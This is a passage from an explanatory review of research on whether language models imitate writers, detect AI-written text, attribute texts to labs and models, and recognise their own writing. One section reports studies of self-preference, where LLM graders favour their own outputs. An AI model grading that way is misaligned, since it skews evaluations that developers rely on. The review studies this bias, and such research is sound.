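Opus 5.5 seems to imitate Reddit users better than GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 imitated bloggers and reviewers, but the results are not directly comparable because Opus 5.5 is newer, worked from what it already knew about each user, and had a more lenient judge. The tests with samples provide little evidence about stored personas, because the models had probably never learned anything about these reviewers or Enron employees. They do show that models can be better at recognising a writer than at imitating one when both tasks rely on samples in the prompt. With one sample per blogger, GPT-4 Turbo usually matched a short post to the right one of ten bloggers. GPT-4o had five samples per blogger, but the verifier accepted only 19% of its blog imitations. The real gap between recognition and imitation is probably smaller, because this comparison involves two models and a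 much stricter test for imitation.

Famous authors are a better test of stored knowledge, because models have been trained on their books and can often name them. *Beyond the surface* found that GPT-4o captured some surface features of Ernest Hemingway's and Mary Shelley's writing, but its imitations overlapped considerably with generic GPT prose even when given examples. WashU's *ChatGPT struggles to imitate famous authors* reports one exception, Mark Twain. Lack of exposure can't easily explain these failures. They are consistent with recognition and imitation being separate skills, or with both drawing on a shared persona that the assistant's usual manner largely hides.

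Further training on an author's books helps decide between those explanations. In a study described in University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), writing experts preferred people's stories to those by an AI given simple instructions. After the AI had trained on real authors' books, even the experts often preferred its writing for both style and quality. The Decoder reports that this training cost about $81 per author and mostly removed the clichés and unnatural politeness of ordinary AI prose. The amount of an author's work used in training did not affect how strongly readers preferred the results.

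If the training had taught the model each author's style from nothing, more text should have helped. The result makes more sense if the model already knew much of what it needed and the training mainly suppressed its tendency to write in a shared persona. But even the smallest training set contained the author's own prose, so the model could have learned the style from that. Readers may also prefer an imitation that a verifier would reject, so preference and verification are different tests.

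## Recognising text written by AI models, including the model's own

The assistant style that spoils models' imitations of other people also makes their own prose easy to recognise. Current models can usually detect AI-written text. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon, a sibling of Argon, detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts from 24 datasets and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts by people. They then tested whether models could identify which AI wrote a text.

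In one study, 34 models from 11 labs wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same 25 prompts per genre. Five models then tried to name the lab and exact model behind each of the 2,542 texts, without a list of candidates.

| Detector | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right lab, texts from the other eight labs | Right exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35% | 11% |
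| Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29% | 0.1% | 0% |

Naming a lab is much easier than naming a person, because picking one of 11 labs takes only about 2.4 nats of evidence and most of the texts were many hundreds of words long. In their explanations, the best detectors associated GPT with hedged claims and a missing Oxford comma, Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and invented sources. Opus 5.5 also recognised 98% of the three big labs' opinion pieces in seven other languages, so it wasn't relying only on English phrases.

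The 99.8% figure means that Fable 5.2 almost never missed a text from a big lab, but it also credited Anthropic and OpenAI with many texts from other labs. As a result, it was right 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% when it named OpenAI. Those percentages depend on the mix of texts. Each model contributed about the same number, whereas GPT and Claude presumably write a much larger share of the AI text that people come across, so the same answers would be right more often on such text.

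Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. For the newer texts, the detectors usually named an older model from the same lab. As with human writers, exposure during training probably explains this. A new Claude model still writes enough like its predecessors to reveal the lab, but the detector's training data included little or no text attributed to the new model.

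### Why detectors mistake Kimi K3 for Claude

Fable 5.2 correctly named the Chinese lab Moonshot for 93% of texts by its model Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6. It never named Moonshot for texts by the next release, Kimi K3. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon all attributed nearly every K3 text to Claude. Similarly, Fable 5.2 recognised 89% of the texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B but 1% of those by Qwen3.8 27B, most of which it attributed to GPT.

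One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The new model can pick up the other's style along with its abilities. Desai and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Moonshot ran a campaign to distil Claude between May and July 2026. They also cite an advisory in which US agencies said that Moonshot had trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot released K3 in July.

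The rival explanation is that a detector falls back on a well-known name when it doesn't recognise a text, much as older assistants kept answering "Scott Alexander". K3 appeared after the June 2026 cutoff of Fable 5.2's training data, so Fable 5.2 could not have learned K3's style directly. Some detectors certainly do fall back on well-known names, since GPT-6.1 Sol named OpenAI or Anthropic for 93% of all the texts and DeepSeek did so for 99%.

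One way to tell the two apart is to compare the detectors' explanations. Opus 5.5 and Argon had already attributed 88% and 93% of the texts by an older model, Kimi K2, to Claude. They also wrongly attributed K3's texts to Claude, but cited far more of Claude's distinctive traits. The reasons they gave may not be the real ones, but if they had only been justifying the answer "Claude", they should have cited about as many of its traits for both models.

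Better evidence comes from Burrows's Delta, a measure of stylistic distance that doesn't use the detectors. Desai and colleagues calculated it from the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. Two random halves of one model's texts were about 0.2 apart. With one exception, the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models were between 0.21 and 0.24 from their nearest model, while these labs' earlier releases were at least 0.27 away. K3's nearest model was a Claude model, and by this measure their texts were almost as similar as two halves of one model's texts. Among models from outside the three big labs, the detectors more often attributed texts to Claude if they came from models closer to Claude than to GPT (rank correlation 0.85).

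Recent models from several labs have also converged on a dense writing style. When the researchers removed the effect of six measures of density, K3 was still closest to a Claude model, but only 48% of its shift towards Claude remained. About half of the shift may therefore reflect this general trend towards denser writing.

Resemblance can't prove distillation, because K3 could also have learned from Claude's writing on the public web. The reports of distillation don't perfectly match the confusions between models either. Anthropic said that Alibaba had distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through 3.7, yet Fable 5.2 easily recognised Qwen3.6 27B as Alibaba's. Distilling coding ability from one model into another might leave the second model's prose largely unchanged. For K3, the change in style and the reported dates make distillation the most likely explanation. Detectors also attributed other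 open models to Claude, but for most of these they cited few of Claude's traits, which suggests that they were defaulting to a name they knew.

### Worse at recognising themselves

Desai and colleagues found that some models recognised their own texts less reliably than those of other models from the same lab. A model with some inner knowledge of how it writes should be especially good at recognising its own texts. Opus 5.5 named Anthropic for 84% of its own texts and for 99% to 100% of those by three earlier Claude models. Fable 5.2, a later model, did better on Opus 5.5's texts (97%) than Opus 5.5 did. Argon named Google for 87% of its own texts and for 93% to 100% of those by other Google models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never named DeepSeek for its own texts. Sol was the only detector that did best on its own lab's texts, but it answered "OpenAI" for 1,808 of the 2,542 texts.

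This is probably because a model's pretraining data can contain plenty of writing by and about its predecessors, but hardly any by the model itself, which did not yet exist. If so, Opus 5.5 recognises Claude's style in much the same way it recognises Joyce Carol Oates's.

In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide which of four model families had written short analyses of political statements. It was right 70% of the time, where chance is 25%. It recognised 97% of Gemini's texts but only 79% of its own. With 40 labelled examples in the prompt, its overall accuracy rose to 99.6%. The texts therefore contained enough evidence to identify the families, but without the examples Claude didn't know their styles well enough, including its own.

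### Self-recognition and self-preference

Researchers first studied self-recognition because developers often use language models to grade other models' output. A grader that favours its own work, a tendency called self-preference, would distort the results. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed models two summaries of a news article and asked which one they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them when asked about quality.

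Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition causes the preference, though they say the correlation can't prove it. The fine-tuning taught a model to pick its own summary from a pair, and the quality test presented the same kind of pair, so the model may simply have kept picking its own. Their experiment with labels is more persuasive. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels identifying who wrote each summary, but on the other set, swapping made no clear difference.

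In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) used a form of security question to test whether models could recognise their own answers. Ten models wrote questions meant to help them recognise themselves, all ten answered the questions, and each then tried to pick out its own answer. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers asked which answer the models preferred. They concluded that the models were picking the best answer, regardless of which model had written it.

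This could also explain part of the earlier result, because a strong model that always chooses the better text will appear both to recognise its own work and to favour it, even though it is only judging quality. It would also explain why Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the stronger GPT models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that capable models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better, although some unjustified preference remained.

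In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025), Choi, Li and colleagues asked whether models can identify the model they are talking to. According to Desai and colleagues' summary, models reliably recognised partners from their own family and could also detect prominent models from other families, such as GPT and Claude. Their success with these other models suggests that they recognise their own family largely because it is familiar, since their training data is likely to cover both.

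### Computer code without its surface cues

Code offers a stricter test, because researchers can change how a program looks without changing what it does. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had models solve 257 short Python problems, then asked each model which of two solutions was its own. They repeated the test after removing comments, documentation and type annotations, renaming the variables and standardising the layout.

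| Model judging | Other author | Own solution is longer | Correct, original code | Correct, altered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 82% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53% | 50% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 31% | 57% |

Most of the models tended to pick the longer, better documented solution as their own. Across 14 pairings, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one. GPT-5 therefore seemed to recognise its own code, while DeepSeek picked GPT-5's code as its own. On the altered code, 10 of 12 results were statistically indistinguishable from chance, and the other two followed length differences that the changes had not removed.

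The altered code still contained evidence of its author. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples distinguished GPT-5's altered solutions from other models' 93% to 96% of the time. *The Hidden DNA of LLM Generated JavaScript* reports that trained classifiers still work after comments are removed and the code is heavily transformed. The models could have used this evidence, but simply asking them did not get them to use it.

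When the models saw one solution at a time, Barkhordar and Thapa scored them by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ · [P(says "yes" | own code) + P(says "no" | other code)].

Balanced accuracy is 50% for a model that always gives the same answer. GPT-5 never claimed a solution as its own, which would have given it an ordinary accuracy of about two-thirds, because other models wrote two-thirds of the solutions. Balanced accuracy stayed between 49% and 58% for all five models on three sets of problems. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found a similar pattern with prose, where most of the ten models rarely claimed any text as their own.

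When asked which of two solutions Claude Opus 4.6 had written, GPT-5.3-Codex was right 8% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so it could distinguish the two styles but matched them to the wrong models. It attributed the documented solution to Claude, but Opus 4.6 had documented only 7 of the 257 solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, documents 98% of its solutions. GPT-5.3-Codex may have applied a stereotype of Claude that didn't fit Opus 4.6, or it may have credited the more polished code to the model it considered stronger.

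These results are weak evidence about Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, because GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the five and the programs averaged just 7 to 20 lines.

### What the model recognises as itself

A model has one source of information about its own writing that no outsider has, which is the probability it assigns to each token. When it samples a text from these probabilities, evidence that it wrote the text, rather than another model, builds up token by token, as does the evidence against an imitation. A model that could use these probabilities would be excellent at recognising its own writing, at least if it read the text in the context in which it wrote it.

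In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey (2026) had five models read replies by all five to the same 20 prompts, and measured the entropy of each model's predictions, meaning its uncertainty about the next token. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own replies. The effect was essentially absent in the smallest models they tested and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in the largest. Llama 3.1 70B's base model did not show it, so post-training seems to produce it.

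A model may still not use this information when someone asks who wrote a text. G. and Lindsey found that models can report when someone else has written the start of their reply, but through a different mechanism from the one that lowers the entropy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models do this by comparing the words with what they had been about to produce. That would not help with an old text in a new conversation, because the model no longer has the earlier intention.

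Even when a model correctly claims a text, it may be recognising a character rather than itself. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write news summaries in the voices of 22 characters. The model, in its normal role as the Assistant, then judged whether it had written them. It claimed the librarian's summaries with an average probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with an average probability of 0.05, although the same network had produced both. It also readily claimed summaries by the base model. When told that it was a pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97.

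The model evidently judged whether a text sounded like the character it was playing, not whether its own weights had produced it. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that the Assistant is one of many personas a model can simulate. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes related work in which researchers found a direction in a smaller Llama model's activations that made it claim or disclaim any text as its own. The existence of that direction doesn't show where the model's knowledge of its own style comes from.

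### Separating self-access from familiarity

To find out whether a model has access to itself, researchers would need to compare it with an outsider who knows its style equally well. They could train two similarly capable models, A and B, on the same labelled samples of both models' writing, then have each judge new texts by both, matched for length and formatting. The measure would be

own-text advantage = ½ · [(A on A's texts − B on A's texts) + (B on B's texts − A on B's texts)].

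Averaging the two differences cancels out the effects of one model being a better judge and one style being easier to recognise. A clearly positive average would be evidence of self-access, while familiarity alone would give an average of zero.

The lab-level results of Desai and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation. On Anthropic's texts, Opus 5.5 scored 95.7% and Argon 98.7%. On Google's, Argon scored 94.7% and Opus 5.5 99.7%. The advantage averages −4 points, so there is no sign of self-access. But the comparison does not control for what each model knew about the other's lab, and scores this close to 100% leave little room for an advantage to appear.

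G. and Lindsey had every model read every other model's text, but measured uncertainty rather than recognition. Barkhordar and Thapa cite work by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour. This comparison controls for familiarity, and the result favours some form of self-access, but the models were predicting behaviour, not recognising prose. None of these studies combines equal training, matched texts and a direct question about who wrote them.
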